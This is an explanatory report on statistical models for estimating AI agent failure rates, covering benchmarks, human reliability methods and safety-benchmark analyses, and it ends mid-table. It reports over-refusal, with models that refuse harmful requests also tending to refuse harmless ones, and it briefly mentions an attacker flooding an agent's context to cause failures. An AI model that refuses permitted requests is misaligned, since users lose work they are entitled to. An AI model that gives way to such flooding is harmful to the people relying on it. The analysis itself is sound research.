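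They fitted models of this kind to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to test whether AI models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. They measured this by the correlation between the rankings that two randomly chosen scaffolds would give on the same tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so on the lowest-scoring benchmark, an AI model's rank under one scaffold would be a poor guide to its rank under another. In the formula, these changes in ranking come largely from the model-by-scaffold term, because a scaffold that helps every AI model equally leaves their order unchanged.

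*Agent psychometrics* instead splits an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, with no interaction between them, and calls this a central contribution based on its results on coding benchmarks. Leaving out the interaction makes it possible to predict how a language model and a scaffold will perform together before anyone has combined them. The findings don't flatly contradict each other, because a formula can predict most results well and still get the order of closely matched AI models wrong. The evidence for the interaction is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because the nine benchmarks that supply nearly all the runs have only two or three scaffolds each, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary.

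Estimating failure probabilities also requires different terms from ranking AI models. A scaffold that makes every AI model fail more often doesn't affect the ranking, so Hardy and colleagues can leave its main effect out of their ranking measures, but a risk analyst has to include it because it raises the failure probability of whichever AI model is in use.

### PromptEval

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to one condition, the wording of the prompt. A prompt template is the fixed text around a question, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter. Testing an AI model with every template on every question is expensive, so evaluators usually choose one template and hope it is typical. Their method, PromptEval, instead uses a small sample of runs to estimate how the score varies across a large set of templates.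 They believe it was the first method to do so.

The formula looks like the Rasch model, except that templates take the place of AI models:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-(template value - question difficulty)))

The template value measures how well a particular AI model does with that template. In the simplest version, each template and each question has its own free number, which is exactly the Rasch model. Other versions calculate the template value from features of the text, such as the number of line breaks or colons, or from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text's meaning. When the value is a weighted sum of such features, the formula is Fischer's linear logistic test model. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.

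The choice of runs matters as much as the formula. If the evaluator picks pairs of template and question purely at random, some templates get many runs and others almost none. PromptEval uses two-way balanced sampling instead:

1. Among the templates with the fewest runs so far, pick one at random.
2. Among the questions not yet tried with that template, find those with the fewest runs so far and pick one at random.
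3. Run that pair, record whether the answer is correct, and repeat until the budget is spent.

The evaluator then scores each template by counting the correct answers seen, adding the predicted probability of success for every untried question, and dividing by the total number of questions. Doing this for all the templates gives the whole distribution of scores, including the median and the worst 5%.

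Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They ran 15 open language models with 100 templates each to get the true distribution for comparison. They report accurate estimates of this distribution from a budget equal to two ordinary single-template runs of the benchmark, about 2% of the full grid. Even the simplest version of the method did much better than averaging the observed answers for each template, because those averages are coarse. At the smallest budget, 200 runs per subject, each template gets two questions, so its observed average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

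In the versions that use text features or embeddings, 200 runs were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extremes needed more. A risk analyst would most want to know the low end, which Maia Polo and colleagues suggest represents a user with no skill at writing prompts. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes that the formula is correct.

PromptEval fits one AI model at a time, and for MMLU one subject at a time. Every AI model gets its own template values, which makes the method robust to some interactions. But the method can't separate the part of a template's effect that all AI models share from the part specific to one, so results from ten AI models don't reduce the number of runs needed for the eleventh. The exception is a version that trains its embedding on earlier models' results.

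The MMLU data suggest that the templates may have little effect that is shared across AI models and subjects. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 percentage points, but templates that worked well for one model didn't reliably work well for another. For most models, the best templates also changed from subject to subject. In the formula with several AI models, these differences would appear as condition-by-model and condition-by-item terms. A separate experiment with an AI judge found more of a shared effect. Some of the 100 templates for the judge's instructions raised the scores of all four models under review, although the models' ranking still changed with 36% of the templates.

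### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released a mixed-model toolkit for evaluators. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with three worked cases. The toolkit is Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance which values of each term are plausible, and the fitted model returns a range of values that are credible given the data.

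In the first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The log-odds of success in each domain come from a shared distribution. The fitted success rates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES weights the two domains equally, so its overall figure is midway between them. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as correcting an overestimate, but equal weights are also a choice. A failure probability should weight coding and reasoning by their shares of the system's actual work.

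The second case adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. Each benchmark's term comes from a distribution centred on its domain's term, and each domain's term comes from a distribution centred on the AI model's term. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, pooling changes little, and the conclusions match those of ordinary significance tests.

Only the third case includes a condition in the sense of the formula. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for agents with tools, which has 165 tasks at three labelled levels of difficulty. The condition is reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate work the AI model does before it acts, in four steps from none to high. Two AI models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of effort, and two others ran only without reasoning. The formula is

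log-odds of success = model + difficulty level + slope × reasoning effort + task

The slope differs for each combination of AI model and difficulty level, so the formula includes a condition-by-model interaction and a coarse condition-by-item interaction. Within each combination the effect is linear, so moving from no reasoning to low effort counts as much as moving from intermediate to high.

More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. A single condition factor for low reasoning effort would have hidden this difference.

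The GAIA results also broke the basic model's assumption that the formula gives the exact probability of success on every run. Each agent attempted a task about ten times, and on most tasks it either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability for each combination of task, AI model and effort level, and uses the formula only to set the mean. If the true probability of success were 50% on every run, ten runs would all have the same result about 0.2% of the time. Under a beta-binomial model with the same mean and a wide spread (a concentration of 1), they would all have the same result 35% of the time. The extra spread stands in for all the interactions that the formula leaves out, such as one AI model never managing to use a particular tool on one task.

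The beta-binomial version fitted the GAIA data better than the same formula without the extra spread, and better than a simpler formula without reasoning effort. The simpler formula also lacked the extra spread, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. The estimated slopes are better evidence of that effect. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a study that adds the same kind of spread to a Rasch model, reports a similar improvement on a mathematics competition and on a test of tool use. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, because ten identical failures on one task are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

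A 2026 follow-up to HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the Bayesian mixed model with three alternatives. Two of them ignore the grouping of results by task and benchmark, and gave biased estimates of performance. The third, the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results, but its estimates varied considerably with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the mixed model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a mixed model relies on its prior assumptions when data are scarce and would be fairly stable even if those assumptions were wrong.

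HiBayES also comes with a rule that risk analysts shouldn't copy, by which Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an agent's failure rate is estimated at 20% to 24% from thousands of nominal runs, and at 5% to 60% from a few runs with long context. An analyst applying this rule would conclude that long context makes no difference, even though the data are compatible with a doubled failure rate. A condition with fewer runs usually has a wider interval, so the analyst would be more likely to conclude that it is harmless.

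### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same type of model, a generalized linear mixed model, to 22 language models. The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). For right and wrong answers, the simplest such model is the Rasch model with the added assumption that question difficulties follow a normal distribution. This treats the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population.

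Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on all questions of the same sort. Suppose an AI model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because a different 100 questions might have been harder or easier. A risk analysis almost always needs generalized accuracy, since a system in use will meet new tasks.

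The usual interval, calculated from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, it is valid but wider than necessary. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares this interval with two alternatives on GPQA-Diamond. Running each question several times and averaging the results gives a narrower interval, and the mixed model gives the narrowest. The accuracy estimates are similar across the methods. The mixed model's narrower interval depends on extra assumptions, including the shape of the distribution of difficulties. If those assumptions are wrong, the interval may be too narrow.

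The model also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and differences between runs of the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether a logical argument is valid. Results varied more between questions on the table problems and more between runs of the same question on the logic problems.

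Two tasks with the same failure rate can therefore need different precautions. In the extreme case where an AI model always fails on 17% of a task's questions and never on the rest, three attempts at each question still leave 17% without a right answer. If the model instead has an independent 17% chance of failing each attempt at any question, all three attempts fail only 0.5% of the time. Retrying, or taking a vote among several runs, would help greatly in the second case but not at all in the first.

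The estimated difficulties of the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that humans and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for humans. Either way, an analyst shouldn't assume that a human label such as "expert" or "hard" measures difficulty for an AI model. The HiBayES formula for GAIA uses the benchmark's own difficulty levels, although its separate term for each task can make up for some of the labels' errors.

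## Does a latent-difficulty model remove the double counting?

Adding condition effects in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, so an analyst who replaces condition factors with condition effects is still multiplying, but with odds instead of probabilities. If two conditions share a cause and each effect includes all of it, the sum counts that cause twice. The difficulty term can remove this double counting, but only if the analyst measures difficulty separately from the conditions.

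### Multiplying odds

SPAR-H's correction for large products, which multiplies the odds of failure by the product of the condition factors, is already an additive log-odds model. To derive this, write b for the base failure probability and F for the product. The corrected failure probability is

p = bF / (b(F - 1) + 1)

and the probability of success is the remainder:

1 - p = (1 - b) / (b(F - 1) + 1)

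Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

p/(1 - p) = F × b/(1 - b)

In log-odds, each condition factor contributes its natural logarithm, so a factor of 5 becomes a condition effect of 1.61. With a base failure probability of 0.01 and three factors of 5, the uncorrected product is 1.25. Adding the effects in log-odds instead gives -4.60 + 3 × 1.61 = 0.23, or a probability of 0.56.

Guidance differs on when to use the formula. Su and colleagues give the rule as three or more adverse conditions, while *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) reserves it for products above 1. Either rule can make a worse situation look safer. For example, a diagnosis with barely adequate time (10), extreme stress (5) and moderate complexity (2) has a product of 1 when these multipliers are applied to the base error probability of 0.01, so the 2011 rule leaves it uncorrected.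 If complexity rises to high (5), the product is 2.5, which the formula reduces to 0.72. Using the formula in every case avoids this drop, because the first estimate becomes 0.50.

The formula still gives the same result whether the analyst has recorded three causes or one cause three times. If the three factors of 5 all describe the same problem, the estimate should be about 0.05, not 0.56. IDHEAS-ECA gives a lower estimate because it adds the amounts by which each modifying factor exceeds 1. Three factors of 5 then multiply the base by 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, which gives 0.13. This is closer to 0.05, but only because adding the factors raises the estimate less than multiplying them does.

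The scale a method uses isn't always obvious. Baweja and colleagues class SLIM, the success likelihood index methodology from the 1980s, as additive. Experts rate a task on several factors, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives an index of likely success. But SLIM then makes the logarithm of the failure probability a linear function of the index, so adding to the index multiplies the probability. Suppose two reference tasks have indices of 2 and 8 and known failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. Every three-point drop in the index multiplies the failure probability by 10, whichever ratings caused it.

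### The easy and hard tasks again

In the earlier example, long context and ambiguous instructions had no effect on failure but were more common on hard tasks. The table compares several ways of predicting the failure rate from the same 10,000 tasks.

| Method | Neither condition | Exactly one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3.1% | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| Multiplied condition factors | 3.1% | 11.0% | 39.6% |
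| One-at-a-time effects added in log-odds | 3.1% | 11.0% | 32.6% |
| Logistic regression on all the tasks, without difficulty | 3.9% | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| Model with difficulty | 3.1% | 11.0% | 18.9% |

For the one-at-a-time effects, the analyst compares tasks that have a single condition with tasks that have neither. The odds of failure are 3.9 times higher, a condition effect of 1.37. Adding it twice gives 32.6%, which is better than 39.6% but still far too high. (The SPAR-H correction gave 29% because it applied the ratio of probabilities, 3.6, to the odds.)

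Logistic regression does much better because it is also fitted to the tasks that have both conditions. This reduces each effect to 0.90, so their sum roughly fits those tasks. Adding an interaction term of -0.73 to the one-at-a-time effects would reproduce every rate in the table exactly. An analyst who has plenty of results for each combination and expects the same mix of tasks in future can therefore predict the failure rate without estimating difficulty.

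But the regression, like the multiplied factors, wrongly implies that shortening the context would help. For tasks with both conditions, it predicts that the failure rate would drop from 19.8% to 9.1%. Its predictions would also be wrong if the mix of tasks changed. If only one task in 17 were hard, tasks with both conditions would fail 11% of the time, but a regression fitted to the old mix would still predict about 20%.

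To measure difficulty separately, the analyst can run each task several times with short context and clear instructions. Half the tasks turn out to fail 2% of the time and half 20%, a gap of 2.5 in log-odds. Running the same tasks with long context or ambiguous instructions changes neither rate, so both condition effects are zero. Since 94% of the tasks that arrive with both conditions are hard, their failure rate is

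0.94 × 20% + 0.06 × 2% = 18.9%

If the mix changes, the analyst updates the share of hard tasks and leaves the effects alone.

Adding a difficulty term doesn't remove the double counting if each task runs only under the conditions it arrived with. A task that fails often under long context may be hard, or the long context may be causing the failures, and more runs of the same kind can't show which. A mixed model will still estimate separate effects for difficulty and context, because it usually assumes that task difficulties follow the same distribution under all conditions. With many runs per task, it would still double count in this example, giving each condition an effect of about 1.1, which triples the odds of failure.

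Human reliability methods separate tasks by difficulty only coarsely. SPAR-H has two types of task, while HEART has nine, each with its own nominal failure probability. SPAR-H also treats complexity as a condition, though it is largely a property of the task, so an analyst multiplies a factor for difficulty by factors for the stress and time pressure that often come with it.

### Conditions that arise and conditions that someone imposes

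Suppose an operator picks a task at random, pads its context with old log files and cuts its instructions down to one vague line. The task now has both conditions, but its chance of failure is 11%, not 18.9%. The operator's choice has nothing to do with how hard the task is, so the chance that it is hard is still 50%:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

Both figures are correct. The 18.9% applies when long context and ambiguous instructions occur in ordinary use, where they are signs of a hard task, and the 11% applies when someone adds these conditions regardless of the task.

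A forecast of how often a deployed agent will fail usually needs the first figure, because users bring tasks and conditions together. An analysis of a deliberate change to the conditions needs the second, for example when a company plans to put a fifty-page policy document into every prompt or an attacker floods the agent's context with irrelevant text. If the attacker targets hard tasks, the share of hard tasks rises again, and so does the failure rate.

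In nuclear risk analysis, the analyst often knows the task before rating the conditions. The guidance by Whaley and colleagues starts from a failure that the risk model already includes, such as a crew's failure to carry out a specific action. When the task is known, the analyst should use that task's difficulty instead of an average over tasks. In the example, that gives 2% or 20%, depending on the task, with or without the conditions.

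When a condition does have an effect, the answers to both questions can be well above the nominal rate. Leaving ambiguity aside, suppose long context doubles the odds of failure on every task. Easy tasks with long context then fail 3.9% of the time and hard ones 33.3%. Because 80% of the tasks that arrive with long context are hard, tasks in that group fail 27.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for tasks that arrive without it. Their odds of failure are 6.4 times as high, although long context only doubles the odds for any given task. If an operator imposes long context on randomly chosen tasks, the failure rate rises from 11% to 18.6%.

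Even in that randomised comparison, the overall failure rate rises from 11% to 18.6%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.85, although the odds double on every task. The gap arises because odds don't average the way probabilities do, not because of confounding or chance, and it grows as tasks become more unequal in difficulty. An analyst who adds an effect estimated from overall failure rates to the log-odds of a particular task will therefore somewhat understate the harm, even with a perfect experiment.

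### Causes outside the task

Task difficulty can only account for causes of failure that are the same on every attempt at a task. Suppose the 10,000 runs in the example are all attempts at one task, half in quiet hours and half in busy hours. The agent fails 2% of the time in quiet hours and 20% in busy hours, because an overloaded server drops some of its requests. Slow tools and shortened search results are both more common in busy hours, but neither causes failure.

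With the same frequencies as before, the numbers in the table don't change. The task's difficulty is identical in every run, so it can't explain why failures coincide with slow tools. Adding up the one-at-a-time effects again gives a prediction of 32.6%. The model needs a term for server load, or data from runs in which someone deliberately slows the tools at random times.

CREAM, the cognitive reliability and error analysis method from the late 1990s, has a rule for conditions that influence one another, but the rule can increase double counting. As Baweja and colleagues describe it, the rating for working conditions depends on the ratings for five other conditions, including the time available and the quality of training. If four of those five reduce performance, the analyst adjusts the rating for working conditions in the same direction. This makes sense if bad organisation has damaged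 the working conditions and the analyst has overlooked it, but if the other ratings already include that damage, the adjustment counts it again.

### Overlapping definitions

Suppose an analyst uses one condition for long context and another for a large number of documents, and the two almost always occur together. The true effect of having too much to read is 1 in log-odds. If the analyst estimates each condition's effect separately, each estimate is close to 1, so adding them gives nearly 2 for a task with both.

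Fitting the two effects together avoids the double counting, because their sum has to match the failures on tasks that have both conditions. But when the conditions are strongly correlated, the fit can't reliably divide that sum between them, and might return 0.5 and 0.5, or 1.3 and -0.3. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between two conditions multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 - r²), and logistic regression behaves roughly the same way. At a correlation of 0.95, a standard error that would be 0.1 without the correlation becomes 0.32. The standard error of the sum is still about 0.1, because when one estimate is too high the other tends to be too low.

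If both estimates are 0.5 with a standard error of 0.32, neither differs clearly from zero. An analyst who drops each "insignificant" condition in turn, without refitting, would lose a total effect of 1 that the data support quite firmly. The analyst should check the joint uncertainty before dropping either condition, and should treat a strong negative correlation between the two estimates as a reason to reread the conditions' definitions. The same correlation appears when two separate problems nearly always occur together, so the estimates alone can't distinguish that case from overlapping definitions.

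SLIM deals with overlap before any estimation. If the experts' ratings on two factors correlate too highly, the experts create one combined scale. Whaley and colleagues leave more to judgement. They warn that a complex action also takes longer, so an analyst might penalise both complexity and available time for the same reason. They advise deciding which one mainly drives performance and penalising only that. For example, the main driver is time if the crew has just five minutes to act, but complexity if the crew faces several malfunctions and misleading instruments. They allow both penalties when each is a problem in its own right.

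This advice suits a method with no data to fit, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on which factors the analyst counts. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time has a factor of 10 and high complexity a factor of 5, so the estimate is 0.1 with time alone, 0.05 with complexity alone and 0.5 with both. HEART allows intermediate estimates because its analysts apply only a proportion of each factor, so that a factor of 5 at 50% becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If two factors of 5 describe the same thing, their product should be 5, but applying each at 50% gives 9. The proportion would have to be 31% to give 5. A fitted model would estimate the equivalent discount from data.

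### Combinations that need an interaction term

A difficulty term doesn't determine how two real effects combine, even if every task's difficulty is known exactly. If either of two conditions alone raises the failure rate from 2% to 10%, the predicted rate with both is 18% if the analyst adds the increases in probability, 38% if they add the increases in log-odds, and 50% if they multiply the two fivefold increases.

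Luce and Tukey's 1964 theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Stanford AIMS Lab uses to justify the Rasch model, provides a test that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The test uses only the order of the failure rates to determine whether the effects could add on any scale.

One requirement is that each condition must push the rate in the same direction whatever other conditions are present. In this example, any joint rate above 10% meets this requirement. A joint rate of 6% does not, because long context then raises the rate when the instructions are clear and lowers it when they are ambiguous. Changing the scale cannot remove this reversal, so the model must include an interaction term.

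When each condition has three levels, additive effects must also satisfy a requirement called double cancellation. Suppose an agent fails more often with medium context and clear instructions than with short context and vague ones. Suppose it also fails more often with long context and vague instructions than with medium context and contradictory ones. If the effects add on some scale, the agent must then fail more often with long context and clear instructions than with short context and contradictory ones. Researchers can test this for an AI model by running each combination enough times to be sure of the order of the failure rates.

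These tests don't determine the joint failure rate, since 18%, 38% and 50% all pass the first one. The analyst has to test the combination or justify the choice of scale.

There is some evidence that certain combinations of conditions do extra harm. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses factor analysis to look for "error contexts", sets of conditions that together raise the chance of human error more than their separate effects would. This supports including interaction terms, but factor analysis relies on correlations, which can also arise when conditions merely occur together. A controlled test of the combination would be stronger evidence.

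### Tasks that need several abilities

Some tasks require more than one kind of ability, and it then matters whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a compensatory model it can, because the abilities add:

log-odds of success = reading ability + coding ability - difficulty

In a non-compensatory model, the agent must succeed at each part, so the probabilities of success multiply:

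P(success) = P(reads correctly) × P(codes correctly)

Each probability on the right has its own Rasch formula. Suppose all the difficulties are zero and an agent has a reading ability of 3 and a coding ability of -1. The compensatory model gives it an 88% chance of success. In the non-compensatory model, its chances are 95% for reading and 27% for coding, so it succeeds at the whole task 26% of the time. A second agent with an ability of 1 in both has the same 88% chance in the compensatory model, but a 53% chance in the non-compensatory model.

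Neither form is right for all work. Baweja and colleagues cite two studies in which Mount, Barrick and Strauss tested whether ability and conscientiousness reinforce each other in job performance and found no interaction, which fits a compensatory model. But an agent that can't open a file can't make up for it by writing excellent code. A developer whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed recalled a method in which two or three factors had "veto power", so if one was present, the others didn't matter. The compensatory formula can't include a veto, because enough ability can outweigh any finite effect.

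The non-compensatory model also offers a reason why conditions may do less harm together than log-odds addition predicts. Suppose the agent misreads the material 1% of the time, or 9% with long context. It misuses a tool 1% of the time, or 9% with an unfamiliar tool. Either mistake ruins the task. The failure rate is 2.0% under nominal conditions, 9.9% with one condition, and with both it is

1 - 0.91 × 0.91 = 17.2%

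Multiplying condition factors would give 49%, and adding effects in log-odds would give 37%. An analyst using a single-ability model would need a large negative interaction term to fit the true rate. The non-compensatory model needs no interaction term because each condition affects a different part of the task.

Human reliability analysts already multiply success probabilities in this way. Whaley and colleagues recommend that most SPAR-H estimates cover both diagnosis and action. For failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, their formula gives 0.2 + 0.02 - 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.216, or 1 - 0.8 × 0.98. IDHEAS-ECA combines three basic influences in the same way: the availability of information, the complexity of the task and the familiarity of the scenario. Baweja and colleagues found no other method that treats these three differently from the rest, and little evidence for doing so. If the same feature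 makes a scenario both unfamiliar and complex, this formula can also count it twice, turning one 10% chance of failure into 19%.

Multiplying failure probabilities is right when harm requires several things to go wrong. If an agent makes an error on 10% of tasks and a separate checker misses 20% of errors, bad output reaches the user on 2% of tasks. If long context doubles the agent's error rate and a rushed review doubles the checker's miss rate, the figure rises to 8%, which is the fourfold increase that multiplying the two factors predicts.

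Even here, shared difficulty can bias the estimate. In the earlier example, the agent fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If its checker misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, a test with errors planted evenly across both kinds of task will measure a miss rate of 30%. Multiplying this by the agent's 11% error rate gives 3.3%. The true figure is 5.1%, because the agent makes most of its errors on the tasks where the checker is weakest. To get the true figure, the analyst has to multiply within each level of difficulty, which gives 0.2% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones, and then average the results.

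## Do AI benchmark results fit a shared scale of difficulty and ability?

The formula for condition effects gives each AI model one ability and each task one difficulty. If it is right, the tasks that are hard for one model are also hard for the others, however much the models differ in overall ability. Results on capability benchmarks, which test skills such as reasoning and coding, come fairly close to this pattern. Describing results on safety benchmarks requires at least two scales, and a model that does well on one kind of safety test often does badly on another.

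### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which is close to the two-parameter model but puts whole benchmarks in the place of items:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

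On the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, their expected scores would be 27% and 73%, respectively. With a slope of 0.3, they would be 5% and 95%, so the benchmark would separate the two sharply but soon become useless for comparing stronger AI models.

Few AI models have taken every benchmark, so the method links benchmarks through AI models that have taken more than one. Suppose an AI model scores 50% on benchmark A and 12% on benchmark B, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1 on the shared scale. B is then about 2 units harder than A. A second AI model that took only B and scored 50% must be about 2 units more capable than the first, and its expected score on A is 88%. This prediction assumes that both benchmarks test the same ability. If A consists of questions about text and B of questions about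 images, the second AI model may just be better with images.

Before fitting, Epoch AI also rescales scores on multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing scores zero, and scores on benchmarks with known errors so that the best possible score is 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had errors in 40% of its hardest tier, so a raw score of 30% on that tier becomes 50%. These adjustments serve the same purpose as the floor and upper limit in the four-parameter model, but their values are set before fitting.

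One dimension doesn't explain all the variation in benchmark scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Epoch's analysis "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" as a sign of a further dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models. A bigger problem appears when the post adds human test-takers to the scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value fits both groups. The post therefore extends the index to four skills.

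Even an index that fit benchmark averages perfectly would not show which kinds of task a model tends to fail, which a risk analyst needs to know. Two AI models could both score 70% on a benchmark that is half arithmetic and half reading, with one failing 10% of the arithmetic and 50% of the reading and the other doing the reverse. The index would give both models the same score, and any failure probability calculated from it would also be the same.

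### METR's time-horizon model

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, uses a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI results at all: the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fit this formula to each AI model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(-slope × (log₂ horizon - log₂ task length)))

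The horizon is the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, so the logarithm of the horizon is the model's ability and the logarithm of a task's length is the task's difficulty. In base 2, each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. With a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, an AI model succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Each AI model has its own slope, whereas in the two-parameter model each item has its own discrimination.

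Predicting AI success from the time people need for a task is a harder test of a shared scale than fitting difficulties to the AI models' own results, because a fitted difficulty can absorb anything that makes AI models fail. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that take people between a few seconds and many hours. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in the tasks' average success rates across AI models. This strongly supports a common order of difficulty within this kind of work. However, averaging across AI models obscures cases where one model fails a task that equally capable models complete. Human labels of difficulty were also a poor guide in NIST's test with science questions.

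Kwa and colleagues also tested whether anything besides task length affects success rates. They gave each longer task one point for every property it had, out of 16 that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes during the task, limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

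That is close to a condition effect with length held fixed. If a task's length predicts a 5% failure rate, three extra points of messiness would raise the rate to about 29%, nearly six times as high. The same three points would raise a predicted failure rate of 40% to 64%, only 1.6 times as high. The regression assumes that messiness lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points whatever the predicted rate, so it can't show whether the effect would be more stable in log-odds. It also gives all 16 properties equal weight, so an analyst can't use it to get a factor for irreversible mistakes or learn whether two of the properties overlap.

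The ratings cover existing tasks, and nobody made a clean task messier to test the effect, so other causes of difficulty may confound it. The tasks also averaged only about 3 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8, so the result is weak evidence about very messy work.

AI models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. If messy tasks required a separate ability, one might expect progress on them to lag or stall, so the similar rates are some evidence for a single scale on which messiness adds to a task's difficulty.

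METR revised its estimates in January 2026 with a new version of the measurement, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and again in March, when a correction to the modelling lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The correction matters little for a trend in which horizons double within months, but it matters more to an analyst who wants the failure probability for a task of a given length.

### Separate scales in safety benchmarks

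Safety benchmarks test whether an AI model behaves acceptably, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that these benchmarks target varied harms rather than a single underlying competence, and larger studies mostly support this.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Most of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, but OR-Bench-Hard penalises over-refusal by rewarding answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers.

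They first fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight ability scores. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that can reproduce the correlations between the eight scores, to the 134 AI models with a valid score on every item. One dimension explained 47% of the variation in ability scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages describe differences between AI models' abilities on whole benchmarks, not how well three numbers per AI model would predict its individual answers.

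Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusal, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (-0.67 to -0.77), which means AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness is only 0.01, so an analyst who knows how strictly an AI model refuses can infer almost nothing about how truthful it is. This is better evidence against a single scale than a negative correlation, which could still fit one scale if strict and lenient models sat at opposite ends and OR-Bench-Hard were scored in reverse.

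The case for a third dimension is weaker. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models to the individual answers, adding a second dimension improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit about twice as much as adding a third. Two dimensions also scored better than three on one of their criteria, but they say they can't clearly decide between two and three.

Scoring methods may also explain part of the grouping. Language models judge the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal group. The two benchmarks in the contextual-harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. The two in the truthfulness group use other automatic scorers. An AI model that refuses in unusual words could lose marks on both string-matched tests, and this would look like a shared ability. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one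 judge would test this explanation.

Averaging the eight scores is hard to defend, whatever the right number of dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. This is the same double counting that affects the list of conditions. In the average, OR-Bench-Hard scores also partly cancel the refusal test scores, which hides the trade-off between them.

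### Safety and reasoning together

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, including safety and reasoning tests. Such a model gives each language model several abilities and lets each question depend on them to different degrees. The two main abilities in the fitted model match general reasoning and safety, although the fitting procedure used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The table gives some correlations between benchmark scores and these two abilities.

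| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
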